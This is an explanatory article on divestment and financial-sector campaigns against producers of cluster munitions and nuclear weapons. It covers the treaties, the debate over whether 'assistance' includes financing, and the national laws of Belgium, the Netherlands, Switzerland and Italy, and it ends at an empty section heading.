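# Divestment and financial-sector campaigns against producers of banned weapons

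## Banned weapons, their producers and their investors

Divestment campaigns try to change what companies do by pressuring those who finance them. Since the early 2000s, campaigners have asked banks, pension funds, insurers and governments to stop financing companies that make cluster munitions and, later, companies that make nuclear weapons. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, support this demand. Many of the companies work in countries that have joined neither treaty, but some of their shareholders and lenders are in countries that have joined at least one, so finance is one of the few ways to influence these companies from outside. A similar question now comes up about frontier AI developers, the private companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Treaties between states would not bind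 these developers directly either, but they also need shareholders and lenders.

### The weapons and the treaties

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that carries many small explosive submunitions, often called bomblets. It typically opens in the air and scatters them over an area that can be larger than a football stadium. Armies developed the weapon during the Cold War mainly to attack groups of tanks, which are hard to hit one at a time.

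Cluster munitions endanger any civilian nearby because they spread their bomblets. The better-known problem is that many bomblets do not explode when they land. *The humanitarian case for universalizing the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Ahmed and Abeel, 2026), an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the early example of Grimsby, an English port bombed in the Second World War. Three quarters of the bomblets failed to explode. People found them on roads, on rooftops and in trees, and children carried some of them home. Three quarters of the 61 casualties came after the attack.

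Countries in the convention have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, or about 120 in each, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). If one in ten failed, a single munition would leave a dozen live bomblets, and an attack normally uses more than one munition. In Laos, unexploded bomblets still kill and maim people more than fifty years after the bombing stopped. Worldwide, cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 through remnants. Civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status was recorded.

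Defenders of cluster weapons point to their military value. In response, Ahmed and Abeel cite a 2008 study by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, which found that the weapons worked adequately against most targets but saw no evidence that they were indispensable. This is a single study, and it predates the war in Ukraine, where both sides have used cluster weapons.

Norway started the negotiations for a ban on cluster munitions, and 107 states concluded them in Dublin in May 2008. The convention took effect on 1 August 2010. Its parties may not use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or assist anyone else in doing so. Whether lending to a producer counts as assistance is disputed. Parties must also destroy their stockpiles within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten, and make violations a crime under their own law.

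The legal definition of a cluster munition covers any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes munitions that release only smoke, flares or electronic countermeasures, and those built solely for air defence. It also excludes munitions with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and has electronic features that destroy it or switch it off if it fails.

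As of September 2026 the convention had 112 parties, and another 12 states had signed but not yet ratified it. Lithuania is the only country to have left. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, and the ICRC called it a deeply worrying sign that states might treat such treaties as rules only for peacetime. Vanuatu joined six months later.

Eighteen countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, and none of them is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists them: the United States and Brazil in the Americas; Russia, Ukraine, Poland, Romania and Greece in Europe; Israel, Iran, Egypt and Turkey in and around the Middle East; and China, India, Pakistan, Myanmar, Singapore and the two Koreas in the rest of Asia. Several have recently produced new ones. Handicap International's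 *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the United States for the first time voted against the yearly UN resolution supporting the convention, joined only by Russia.

Parties to the convention have a much better record than non-parties. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008. Selection probably explains part of the difference, since a government that expects to need a weapon is less likely to agree to ban it.

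The nuclear treaty is similar but has less support. It forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and every nuclear-armed state stayed away from the conference. By late November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Together they make up just over half the world's countries.

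None of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts another 33 "umbrella" states, which rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence, and 29 of those are in Europe. The only European parties are Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino. Opponents argue that the treaty is divisive and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. On 4 December 2026 the treaty's members closed their first review conference with a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a fallacy, Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

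"Banned" here means banned for the states that have joined the relevant treaty. A South Korean company that makes cluster rockets for the South Korean army breaks no treaty, because South Korea has not joined the cluster munitions convention. The Netherlands has joined, and it can legislate for its own investors, including a Dutch pension fund that owns shares in that company. The same fund's shares in a maker of nuclear missiles raise no such treaty question, because the Netherlands has not joined the nuclear ban treaty. Campaigners against nuclear weapons therefore have much less law to rely on in the European countries where many large investors are based.

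### How money reaches a producer

A producer here means a company that makes a banned weapon or a key component of one, though people disagree about where to draw the line. Outside money reaches such a company, or seems to, through four channels. Suppose a rocket manufacturer needs $100 million for a new factory.

- **Loans.** A bank lends the company $40 million. The company has $40 million more in its account and will pay it back with interest.
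- **Underwriting.** The company raises the other $60 million by issuing bonds, which are tradable promises to repay. A second bank underwrites the issue: for a fee, it finds investors and typically commits to buying whatever they leave. The company can count on its $60 million, less the fee.
- **Purchase of new securities.** A pension fund buys $10 million of these bonds as they are issued. Its money goes, by way of the underwriter, to the company.
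- **Trading of existing securities.** Two years later the pension fund sells its bonds to an insurer for $9.5 million. The insurer's money goes to the pension fund. The company receives nothing and loses nothing, and it still owes the same $10 million, now to the insurer.

A company gets money when it issues new shares. After that, investors pay each other for them. When a fund sells its shares in a weapons maker on the stock exchange, another investor buys them, and no money leaves the weapons maker.

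Underwriting and the purchase of new securities describe the same transaction, so adding the underwriter's $60 million to the investors' $60 million counts the same money twice. Trading in existing shares and bonds also matters somewhat to the company, because their price influences the terms on which it can sell new ones and because whoever holds the shares can vote at its annual meeting.

Campaigners object to all four channels. *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, calls on banks and funds to cut every financial link with a producer, including holdings through index funds and loans for the company's civilian projects. Most makers of cluster munitions also make other products and can move money between them, so a loan for a civilian product frees the company's own cash for weapons. Beenes and Uiterwaal therefore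 reject the common compromise in which a bank refuses to finance the weapon itself but still does other business with its producer.

The argument is strong for loans and new securities but weaker for shares traded on an exchange, because those trades give the company no new cash to move around. Beenes and Uiterwaal's broader claim, that without money there can be no production, also needs qualifying, because the money need not come from banks or investors. A company can pay for a factory with its profits or with advance payments from the defence ministry that orders the rockets. Beenes and Uiterwaal leave most state-owned producers off their list because they could find no outside financiers to name.

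### What divestment is for

People who want investors to drop a producer usually have one or more of three aims, which are easy to confuse. Each aim needs its own kind of evidence.

One aim of divestment campaigns is to raise the producer's cost of capital, the return it must offer to obtain money. If enough lenders and investors refuse, those who remain can ask for a higher return. If a rocket manufacturer had to pay 5.5 percent instead of 5 percent on $60 million of bonds, for example, it would pay an extra $300,000 a year. To show that a campaign caused such an increase, a researcher has to compare the producer's borrowing costs or share price with those of similar companies that nobody shunned. Even if the campaign did cause it, an extra $300,000 a year may not change anything the company does, especially if it can pass the cost on to a government customer.

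Divestment campaigns also aim to stigmatize the product. The amount of money withdrawn hardly matters for this purpose. When a well-known pension fund publicly drops a company, it tells politicians, customers, employees and other investors that the business is disreputable, and campaigners hope they will act on that. Share prices are poor evidence of whether this works. Better evidence would be what companies and governments did afterwards and the reasons they gave at the time. Even if a company stops production after a campaign, the campaign may not be the cause, because the treaty banning the weapon also stigmatizes it and orders may be falling anyway.

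The third aim is to avoid profiting from prohibited weapons. Beenes and Uiterwaal argue that anyone who invests in a producer profits from them, and many savers would rather not, whatever effect their refusal has. A complete list of a fund's holdings is enough to show whether it meets this aim. A fund can meet it even if another investor buys the shares, although that purchase is a serious objection to divestment meant to deprive the company of money.

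The aims also call for different behaviour. A fund that only wants to avoid complicity can sell quietly. Stigmatising producers requires publicity, so Beenes and Uiterwaal ask financial institutions to tell producers why they are divesting. Raising producers' cost of capital requires investors with a large share of the market to act together, because producers can easily replace a few who abstain.

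Investors can choose among divestment, exclusion and engagement. Divestment means selling what one already owns for ethical reasons. Exclusion is a standing rule against holding or financing a company. The two often go together, but a fund can exclude a company it has never owned, and it can buy back shares it has sold if it adopts no rule against holding them. Engagement means staying invested and using votes and private conversations to change what the company does. The investor keeps its influence as a shareholder but continues to profit from the weapon in the meantime. It can threaten to sell if talks fail, though it would lose its vote by selling.

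### The campaigners

Much of the early work came from Belgium and the Netherlands. In October 2009 Netwerk Vlaanderen (renamed FairFin in 2012), a Belgian group concerned with the ethics of banking, and the Dutch group PAX (called IKV Pax Christi until 2014) published the first edition of the report that Beenes and Uiterwaal later updated. It lists the producers, the institutions that finance them and the institutions that refuse to. PAX runs this work as the Stop Explosive Investments campaign within the Cluster Munition Coalition, an international alliance that Human Rights Watch and other non-governmental organisations launched in November 2003 to get cluster munitions banned. The coalition also publishes the annual *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the source of most current figures on casualties and production. The main body working against nuclear weapons is the International Campaign to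 Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which has pressed banks and pension funds to drop the companies that build them. ICAN won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in bringing about the nuclear ban treaty.

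## Does the treaty ban on assistance cover financing?

The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not mention loans, shares or bonds. Campaigners who argue that it outlaws investment in producers rely on Article 1(1)(c). Under that article, each party undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce anyone to engage in any activity" that the convention bans for its parties. Production is one of those activities, so the dispute is about whether financing a producer assists production.

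The word "anyone" in Article 1(1)(c) matters because every country that still makes cluster munitions is outside the convention. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that helps another is liable only if the act would be unlawful for both, but Article 1(1)(c) has no such condition. *Explosive Investments* (Graf 2022) gives the example of Switzerland, a party, which would breach the convention by helping the United States, a non-party, make cluster munitions.

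### Interpreting the clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31 starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and also considers how the parties later apply the treaty. Article 32 allows lawyers to consult the negotiating record, mainly to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity. Graf applies these rules and concludes that Article 1(1)(c) covers every form of investment in a producer.

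The argument from ordinary meaning is that to assist is to help, and an investor helps a company stay in business and therefore keep producing. The equally authentic Russian text uses the everyday verb for helping, in a form that describes an ongoing action. Graf infers from this that help counts whether or not it achieves anything. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992 has an almost identical clause, and a widely accepted commentary on it lists financial resources among the forms of assistance.

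"Encourage" and "induce" are narrower, because they imply that the investor expects the company to do something in return. Graf concedes that this is true only of loans made specifically for a weapons project. An ordinary lender wants to be repaid with interest, and many loan agreements forbid the borrower to spend the money on prohibited weapons. The case against general loans and shareholdings therefore depends entirely on the word "assist". A loan to build a bomblet factory plainly assists the company, but it is much less clear that a fund does so by buying the company's existing shares from another investor.

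The treaty's object and purpose favour a broad reading of the ban. The preamble's goal is to end the suffering caused by cluster munitions "for all time", and Article 1 commits parties "never under any circumstances" to engage in the activities it prohibits. Graf argues that it would be strange for such a treaty to let its parties finance the production of weapons they may not make themselves. But almost any restriction on producers would serve the treaty's goal, so the goal does not show how far the negotiators meant the ban to extend.

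The negotiating record supports neither side. Delegates in Dublin argued at length about the assistance clause, but their concern was military alliances, and investment did not come up. The United States had announced that it would not join, and its NATO allies wanted to know whether fighting alongside American forces would make them guilty of assistance. Graf correctly points out that nothing in the record contradicts the broad reading, but nothing in it suggests that states knowingly accepted a ban on investment either. The negotiators also left out the words "in any way", which appear in the chemical weapons clause. According to a 2010 commentary on the convention, they were removing redundant language and responding to the worry about joint operations, so the omission is probably weak evidence about finance.

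### How many states agree

The answer therefore depends largely on later practice. When the Dublin conference ended, the Cluster Munition Coalition asked governments to declare that the convention prohibits investment, and at first none did. By July 2022, when Graf published the most detailed count, 38 states had made supportive statements and another 11 had passed laws on such investment. Sweden and Japan had also made statements, but neither affirmed that the clause covers investment. The ICRC was long silent on the matter, but in 2020 it recommended that states prohibit investment as a form of assistance.

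The count of 49 states includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) lists as having signed but not ratified. Without it, the count is 48 of 108 parties, or 44 percent. The total of 108 parties comes from a 2020 UN source, so the comparison may describe the position in 2020 better than in 2022.

These states also do not all agree with one another. Of the 38 with supportive statements, 23 made only general declarations. The Republic of the Congo, for example, agreed that the convention prohibits "investment in the production of cluster munitions", and Chad used similar words in 2018, citing Article 1. Both governments referred to investment in production, so someone who thinks the clause covers only money meant for the weapon could agree with them.

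Australia is also among the 38, but its attorney general said in 2010 that investors would commit an offence only if they intended to assist, encourage or induce production. A bank that lends to earn interest could argue that it has no such intention. France's deputy defence minister took a stricter position the same year, saying that any direct or indirect financial help would be a crime if the investor knew that the recipient made or traded in cluster munitions.

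Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, later practice is authoritative only if it establishes that the parties agree on an interpretation. Statements and laws from fewer than half of the parties, with differences this large, do not clearly establish agreement, although lawyers may still use them as a supplementary aid. Graf describes the practice both as a clear trend and as confirmation of the broad reading, but the evidence supports the more modest claim, that there is a clear trend. The Stop Explosive Investments campaign words its own claim carefully, saying that a growing group of states indicates that investments "are or can be seen as banned".

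### What the parties have agreed together

Documents adopted by all the parties are better evidence of agreement than individual statements, and the wording of these documents on investment has been cautious. At their first review conference, in Dubrovnik in 2015, the parties adopted an action plan under which states "may wish to consider" national laws prohibiting investment in producers (Stop Explosive Investments, *Countries' best practices*, 2018).

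Investment was on the agenda again for the third review conference, in Vientiane, Laos, in September 2026. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Vientiane Capital Action Plan on the implementation of the CCM, 2027-2031* (2026), dated 17 July, encouraged parties to consider legislation addressing investment in producers of cluster munitions and their key components, and proposed counting the parties that had enacted such laws. "Encouraged" is a little stronger than "may wish", but "addressing" investment is weaker than prohibiting it, and the plan would not be legally binding. The chapter on national laws in the accompanying *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan (2022-2026)* (2026) does not mention investment.

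The conference agreed on a final action plan, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026). That account covers the plan's environmental commitments and does not show whether the final text kept the sentence on investment.

The draft is some evidence against the broad reading. The same paragraph called on parties to ensure that they had criminal penalties for assisting in prohibited activities, and separately encouraged them to consider laws on investment. If investment already counted as assistance, the penalties would have to cover it and the extra encouragement would be unnecessary. This is not conclusive, because diplomats sometimes repeat an existing duty in softer words to keep everyone's support. But these plans show little sign of a shared belief that the convention already prohibits investment.

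### The case for a narrower reading

Some legal scholars doubt that the clause has a precise meaning. In 2012 Koningisor compared the assistance clauses in the treaties on nuclear proliferation and on biological, chemical and cluster weapons. She found no common definition and concluded that states had deliberately preserved the ambiguity, although she saw a trend towards broader readings. The 2010 commentary on the cluster munitions convention took a middle position. It said that state practice was sufficient to conclude that a ban on investment "cannot be excluded", and that more practice and national laws would clarify the clause's meaning.

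The most serious problem for the broad reading is linking the money to the weapon. In the law of state responsibility, assistance must contribute significantly to the wrongful act. Graf looks for guidance in a debate about international lenders. The International Monetary Fund has argued that its loans support a country's finances too generally to make the Fund responsible for what the government does. Development banks usually lend for a particular project, which ties them more closely to any abuses in that project.

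A general corporate loan looks more like the Monetary Fund's lending than a development bank's. Graf nevertheless treats it as prohibited, distinguishing general aid to a state from any money provided to a company known to make cluster munitions. This distinction is defensible, since a company that makes weapons is much closer to their production than a government with many other responsibilities. But it does not follow from the analogy with these lenders, and a court could reasonably ask for evidence that the loan helped pay for the weapon.

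Graf replies that banks virtually never lend for a specific controversial weapon. They provide general corporate funding, which the company can spend as it likes, so a ban limited to project loans would apply to almost nobody. This is a strong reason for states to adopt a broader rule, but a weaker argument about what the existing clause means. Even if the clause barely affected commercial finance, it would still prohibit many other kinds of help, such as supplying components or technical advice.

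### Three investments under both readings

Suppose a party to the convention owns a bank and a pension fund, and a foreign company makes both trucks and cluster rockets.

If a state's bank lends a company $40 million to build a production line for banned rockets, the loan is prohibited assistance on either reading of the ban, because the bank knows what the money is for and the company spends it on the weapon. The loan probably counts as encouragement too.

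The bank then offers the company a $100 million credit facility for general business, on condition that none of it goes to prohibited weapons. The company borrows $60 million and builds a truck factory. On the narrow reading, the state has done nothing wrong because none of the bank's money reached the rockets, but on Graf's reading it has breached the convention because its bank knowingly funded a producer. The campaigners' argument that civilian loans free cash for weapons applies here only if the company would have built the truck factory anyway.

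Finally, the pension fund puts $50 million into an index fund, which buys shares of every company on a list. The rocket manufacturer makes up 0.02 percent of the index fund's holdings, so the pension fund has an indirect stake of $10,000. If the index fund bought these shares on the stock exchange, the manufacturer received no money from the purchase, so on the narrow reading there is no assistance.

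Graf would treat buying shares as assistance however small the amount, but only if the investor knows about the weapons. Graf accepts that a private investor who buys an index fund probably does not know that it includes a producer. A state pension fund would find it harder to claim ignorance, especially after campaigners have published the company's name, and some scholars think that states should have to check before they invest in high-risk industries. Even so, the broad reading is least convincing for small indirect stakes, because a $10,000 stake would breach the convention as soon as someone at the pension fund read the list of holdings.

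### The nuclear ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a nearly identical clause, Article 1(1)(e), which does not name financing either. The phrase "assist, encourage or induce" comes from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions reused it. An authoritative answer on financing under one of these treaties would therefore influence how lawyers read the others.

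The nuclear clause keeps the words "in any way", so it looks slightly broader than the cluster munitions clause. But in a 2019 commentary on the nuclear treaty, Stuart Casey-Maslen, who co-wrote the 2010 commentary, concluded that the clause prohibits funding a nuclear weapons programme but does not impose "a blanket prohibition on investment". Graf finds this surprising, because Casey-Maslen had earlier written that assistance under the landmine treaty includes financing. The two positions are compatible if the earlier remark referred to financing the weapon itself.

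The difference matters greatly to campaigners. If Casey-Maslen is right, a party to the nuclear treaty may not finance a warhead programme, but it may lend to or hold shares in an aerospace company that builds warheads among many other things.

### Why the clause does not bind banks

Even if Graf is right, a private bank cannot breach the Convention on Cluster Munitions, because the duties in Article 1 fall on "each State Party". Article 9 requires each party to make the prohibited activities a crime when they are carried out by people or on territory under its jurisdiction. So if financing is assistance, the state has to forbid its banks to finance producers, and a bank that does so anyway breaks national law. Courts in a few legal systems may be able to apply the treaty directly, but in most systems they need a statute.

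Switzerland, for example, joined the convention in 2012, but Graf reports that UBS, Credit Suisse and the Swiss central bank kept investing in producers for some years afterwards. On the broad reading, the central bank's investments could put Switzerland itself in breach if the bank counts as part of the state. UBS and Credit Suisse were bound only by Swiss law. International guidelines on business and human rights apply to companies more directly, but they are voluntary and do not refer to disarmament treaties.

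Many parties have little law for a court to apply. By mid-2026, 67 of the 112 parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had adopted measures to carry it out or had declared their existing ones sufficient, according to the convention's draft action plan. The draft review document records no compliance concerns raised by other governments under Article 8, the treaty's formal procedure, about investment or any other subject since the previous review conference.

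A general criminal law against assisting production may not be enough either. Depending on the country, a prosecutor might have to prove that the bank knew about the weapons, or even that it intended its loan to help make them. The bank can answer that it lent the money to make a profit. Graf therefore recommends that national laws explicitly prohibit investment and carefully define what an investor must have known or intended.

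## National laws against investing in producers

Belgium banned the financing of cluster munition producers in March 2007, fourteen months before states agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Its law forbids anyone to give credit or bank guarantees to a company that makes or trades in submunitions or anti-personnel mines, or to buy that company's shares or bonds for their own account. The ban covers Belgian and foreign producers, and anyone already financing such a company must stop as far as the contract allows. By 2016 it also covered makers of uranium munitions and armour.

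Few countries have followed. In April 2026 the Convention on Cluster Munitions' secretariat (2026) counted 12 of the 112 states parties as having laws that prohibit investment. Campaigners and academics usually give the figure as 11, as did the secretariat's *States Parties with specific implementation law for CCM* (2019). A later edition of that list added Afghanistan and named the 12 states below. The Law Library of Congress's 2016 survey, *Laws Prohibiting Investments in Controversial Weapons*, covers eight because it was limited to Europe.

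| State | Adopted | Who must comply | What the law forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2007 | Everyone | Credit, guarantees and own-account purchases of securities for companies involved in submunitions or mines |
| Ireland | 2008 | Managers of central government money | Investing in makers of cluster munitions, mines or their components |
| Luxembourg | 2009 | Everyone | Knowingly financing cluster munitions |
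| New Zealand | 2009 | Everyone | Providing funds meant or known to be for developing or producing cluster munitions |
| Italy | 2011 and 2021 | Everyone (2011); financial firms (2021) | Financially assisting production (2011); any financing of companies involved in cluster munitions or mines (2021) |
| Netherlands | 2012 | Financial firms | Lending to, or dealing in the securities of, companies that make or sell cluster munitions |
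| Samoa | 2012 | Everyone | As in New Zealand |
| Switzerland | 2012 | Everyone | Financing banned weapons directly, or indirectly to get round the ban |
| Liechtenstein | 2013 | Everyone | As in Switzerland |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 2014 | Everyone | As in New Zealand |
| Spain | 2015 | Everyone | Financing cluster munitions or mines |
| Afghanistan | By 2021 | Not stated in the secretariat's list | Investing in cluster munitions |

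The total probably overstates the number of working laws. Afghanistan's law dates from the government that the Taliban overthrew in 2021, and no authority supervises compliance with several of the others.

### Financing the company or financing the weapon

These laws differ most in whether they ban financing a producer or only financing its cluster munitions. Suppose the foreign company that makes both trucks and cluster rockets asks banks in several countries for a $100 million loan for general business.

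In the Netherlands, a decree on financial markets has required financial firms since January 2013 to take "adequate measures" to ensure that they do not lend to a company that makes, sells or distributes cluster munitions or essential parts of them. They may not buy or offer its securities either. The same restrictions cover financing for a parent that owns more than half of such a company, because otherwise a manufacturer could move its cluster munitions business into a subsidiary and keep borrowing. The rule does not restrict financing for makers of parts that also have other uses, and it does not bind private individuals or Dutch institutions' subsidiaries abroad.

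Switzerland's War Material Act, as amended from February 2013, allows banks to lend to producers of banned weapons but prohibits loans and gifts that pay for developing, making or acquiring the weapons. It prohibits buying a producer's shares or bonds only if the investor does so to get round the ban on direct financing. In 2014 a member of parliament proposed extending the ban to every investment in a producer. The government objected that this went beyond the aim of preventing circumvention, and the lower house rejected the motion in February 2016. Swiss law therefore comes close to the narrow reading of the treaty's assistance clause.

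New Zealand's position is less certain. Its 2009 act defines funds very broadly, as "assets of every kind", a definition that Human Rights Watch (2015) singled out in a comparison of national laws. But an investor commits an offence only if they intend the funds to be used to develop or produce cluster munitions, or know that the company will use them that way. Beenes and Uiterwaal think it unclear whether the act covers general corporate loans. It seems to cover a loan to a company that makes only cluster rockets, since any lender would know how the money would be used, much more clearly than a loan to a company that mostly makes trucks. Samoa and Saint Kitts and Nevis copied the wording, so the same uncertainty applies to their laws. The laws of Luxembourg and Spain, which prohibit financing the weapons without mentioning the companies that make them, are just as hard to apply to general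 loans.

The Dutch and Belgian bans both exempt financing for a producer's clearly defined projects that have nothing to do with the banned weapons, such as a truck factory. Belgium requires the producer to confirm this in writing, and a Dutch bank needs some similar assurance. Beenes and Uiterwaal, who also oppose civilian loans to producers, criticise the exemption. Italy's 2021 law bans financing producers and has no such exemption.

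### Index funds

The manager of an index fund cannot drop one company without departing from the index. Belgium therefore exempted funds whose stated policy is to follow an index. The Netherlands exempts transactions based on an index if producers make up less than 5 percent of it, and applies the same limit to investment funds that other managers run.

The Dutch limit of 5 percent rarely matters. A €1 billion index fund could hold €49 million of producers' shares and stay within it, and Beenes and Uiterwaal note that producers do not usually reach 5 percent of an index. The Dutch exemption is therefore almost as wide in practice as the Belgian one, and ordinary savers in both countries can own shares in producers without anyone breaking the law.

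Ireland has stricter rules on funds, but they apply only to public money. Before investing it in a fund, an official must investigate the fund and be satisfied that there is no "significant probability" that the money will end up in a munitions company. The Irish act still allows derivatives based on a financial index, which let the state earn the same returns without owning the shares.

### What the investor must know

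The first draft of Luxembourg's law banned direct and indirect financing of cluster munitions outright. In June 2008 the country's bankers' and fund associations objected that a bank can never be completely sure that a client or transfer has no link to these weapons, and proposed that the law only ban "knowingly" financing them. Parliament adopted the word, but the law does not specify how much an investor must find out before investing.

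Swiss law favours investors even more. Someone who merely accepts that an investment might break the rules commits no offence, so a banker who suspects that a client makes banned weapons may be legally safer not asking. Bankers still have a fair complaint, because it is difficult to trace what every borrower's subsidiaries make.

An official list of producers would largely solve both problems. A bank could check a name in minutes and could not later claim ignorance. In 2007 Belgium's parliament passed a law requiring the government to publish a list of producers, their majority owners and the funds that held their securities by 1 May 2008. More than ten years after the law passed, the responsible minister still had not published the list, according to Beenes and Uiterwaal.

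Belgium's finance minister told the senate in 2008 that the law applied even though the list of companies was missing. That is doubtful, because the statute defines financing in terms of companies "on the list", and a defendant could argue that without a list nobody has financed a listed company.

### Supervision and penalties

Some of these laws set severe penalties. Luxembourg's provides for five to ten years in prison, New Zealand's for up to seven years or a fine of up to NZ$500,000, and Belgium's for up to five years and a fine of up to €25,000. But most of the laws make nobody responsible for checking compliance. Spain's criminal code does not mention financing, so Beenes and Uiterwaal conclude that a Spanish court probably could not impose a criminal penalty for it. Ireland's act attaches no penalty to forbidden investments, although the state's investment fund has published the names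 of the companies it excludes under the act, 19 of them in 2016.

The Netherlands has the clearest arrangements. Its financial markets regulator, the AFM, can fine a firm that breaks the rule or refer it to prosecutors. The standard fine is €500,000 and the maximum is €1 million, but the AFM can reduce the fine to zero for a minor breach. To check compliance, the AFM uses a list that a group of financial firms and interest groups agrees on each year. The first version named 12 companies, including Lockheed Martin and Textron of the United States, Hanwha of South Korea and Norinco of China. Firms remain responsible for avoiding producers that are not on the list. The Law Library of Congress found in 2016 that the AFM had not published the later versions.

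In Switzerland, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs is responsible, but the authorities planned to check only where they had grounds to suspect a breach.

Beenes and Uiterwaal reviewed 11 national laws in 2018, including how each state enforces its law, and mentioned no prosecution or fine under any of them. This is weak evidence that there were none, because they were describing statutes rather than searching court records, and regulators can settle matters privately. An absence of penalties could mean that investors obeyed, that nobody checked, or that the exemptions left little to punish. The exemptions are probably part of the explanation in Switzerland, since large banks kept investing in producers for some years after the country joined the treaty.

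In August 2016, journalists reported that several funds in KiwiSaver, New Zealand's voluntary retirement savings scheme, held shares in makers of cluster munitions and landmines. Some of the workers' savings had been invested in these companies through index funds. Several providers sold the holdings after the publicity. Prosecution under New Zealand's law would have been difficult because the act requires intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove when a fund has only bought existing shares from other investors. The law may still have mattered indirectly, because the journalists could point out that the country had banned the weapons and made investing in their production a crime.

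### Italy's attempt at a complete ban

Italy's 2011 act ratifying the treaty made financially assisting the production of cluster munitions a crime punishable by three to twelve years in prison. Like the Spanish and Luxembourg laws, it does not make clear whether a general loan to a producer counts as assistance. Campaigners wanted a more detailed law, and a senator had introduced a bill in April 2010. Parliament passed a version in October 2017, but President Sergio Mattarella sent it back because of its provisions on penalties. Parliament adopted the revised text, Law 220, in December 2021.

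Italy's Law 220, *Misure per contrastare il finanziamento delle imprese produttrici di mine antipersona* (2021), prohibits every form of financial support for companies involved in anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions, including loans, guarantees, shareholdings and purchases of securities. It applies to banks, insurers, asset managers, pension funds and the foundations that own stakes in banks, and it bars producers from public funding programmes. A firm that breaks the ban faces a fine of €150,000 to €1.5 million. Its managers face fines of €50,000 to €250,000 each, unless their conduct is a crime, which would bring heavier penalties. Managers who are fined are also deemed unfit to hold office for between two months and three years.

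Italy's ban extends to companies that make the weapons through an affiliate. Italian law presumes that a company is an affiliate when another company can cast 20 percent of the votes at its shareholders' meeting, or 10 percent if it is listed. Italian banks could therefore be barred from investing in an industrial group with a 10 percent voting stake in a listed rocket manufacturer. The Dutch rule would cover that group only if it owned more than half of the manufacturer.

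Law 220 originally required the supervisors to publish a list of producers within six months. Parliament amended the law in 2022, and firms must now consult "publicly available lists" instead. The central bank, the pension and insurance supervisors and the finance ministry issued instructions only in July 2024, and firms had six months to comply (Banca d'Italia, COVIP, IVASS e MEF, 2024). Before financing a company, firms must check its name and those of its subsidiaries and affiliates against a public list, and check again whenever the list changes. If their sources disagree, they must record why they chose one over another. They must also examine high-risk clients more closely and tell their supervisor about any breach and what they have done about it.

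The instructions do not say which list to use or how to treat index funds. *Contrasto al finanziamento delle imprese produttrici di mine antipersona* (Naccarato, 2025), a lawyer's analysis for the finance industry, reports that when firms asked about funds, the supervisors replied that the law contains no exemption for indirect investments. The supervisors added that they had no power to set a minimum threshold, so each firm would have to design its own controls. Naccarato found that some firms responded by excluding producers from every kind of investment. Others tended not to apply the exclusion to products in which they did not choose the securities, such as other managers' index funds, and judged these case by case.

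No regulator has vetted any of the lists in circulation. The best-known list, from Nummus, a consultancy partly owned by the Italian Bishops' Conference, began with 23 companies. They include Lockheed Martin, which is in the S&P 500, a share index that many exchange-traded funds track. D'Angerio reported in *Anti-personnel mines, an Italian law somewhat difficult to enforce* that the bank Bper refused to sell a customer a defence fund in early 2025 because the fund held companies on the Nummus list. Another bank was considering doing the same. Nummus refused Lockheed Martin's request to be removed, D'Angerio reported in *Cluster bombs, Lockheed remains on Nummus' black list*. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the pension fund for BNP Paribas's Italian staff discovered it owned shares in another company on the list, Hindustan Aeronautics of India.

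These cases show that the law has changed what some Italian firms sell and what they look for in their own portfolios, but that firms still disagree about the same securities. Naccarato suggests that a firm may satisfy the law by keeping a record that it consulted one list, even if a company missing from that list appears on others. The supervisors have said that firms are not responsible for errors in the lists. A bank that wants to keep selling a popular fund therefore has a reason to prefer a short list, although it must be able to explain its choice.

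In 2022 the central bank's financial intelligence unit (UIF) created a category for suspicious transactions linked to these producers, according to its *Segnalazioni di operazioni sospette*. The pensions magazine IPE reports that the insurance supervisor has also started its own checks.

### Attempts to go further

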